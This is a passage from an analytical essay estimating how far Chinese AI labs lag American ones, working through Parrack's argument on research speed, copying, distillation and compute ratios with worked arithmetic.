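
With Pilz and Khan's tenfold gap, the same rule would make American research about 3.2 times as fast.

If every lab had to discover everything for itself, the Chinese lab would make as much progress in a year as the American one makes in 12 ÷ 1.9 = 6.3 months, so it would fall another 5.7 months behind each year. Starting from R1's 4.3-month lag, China would have been about 15 months behind by December 2026, but it was not that far behind on any test here.

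Parrack's estimate could still be right about research. The advantage is recent and should increase as AI does more of the work, so 2025 is a poor test of it. A follower can also skip the leader's failed experiments and only has to find out what worked. As long as copying is easy, faster American research helps both sides advance. Parrack accepts that distillation or stolen model parameters could wipe out much of the American lead overnight, and therefore wants labs to give up some of that lead to improve security.

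This is part of Parrack's larger argument that the United States could accept slower frontier research for the sake of safety, because its advantage in compute is worth more than its few months' lead in models. Even if Chinese models were equally good, American companies could run nine times as many of them. If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9, and each used 0.5 units for research, China would have 0.5 units left for everything else and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much.

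So the lag in models should grow if copying gets harder or the ratio of compute keeps rising, and both now look likely. If Moonshot loses half its compute, as its own forecast for the end of overseas rentals implies, it would fall 3.2 months further behind by the formula. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese labs lose access to chips and to distillation. Going from K3.1 Pro's three-month lag to nine months would take a 3.6-fold loss of effective compute relative to the Americans. At Moonshot, losing rented chips alone would cause that only if they make up over 70 per cent of its total compute.

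The gap in ability could widen even if the lag in months stayed the same. If AI research speeds up, each month brings more progress, so a model three months behind in 2027 could trail by more than a model three months behind in 2026.
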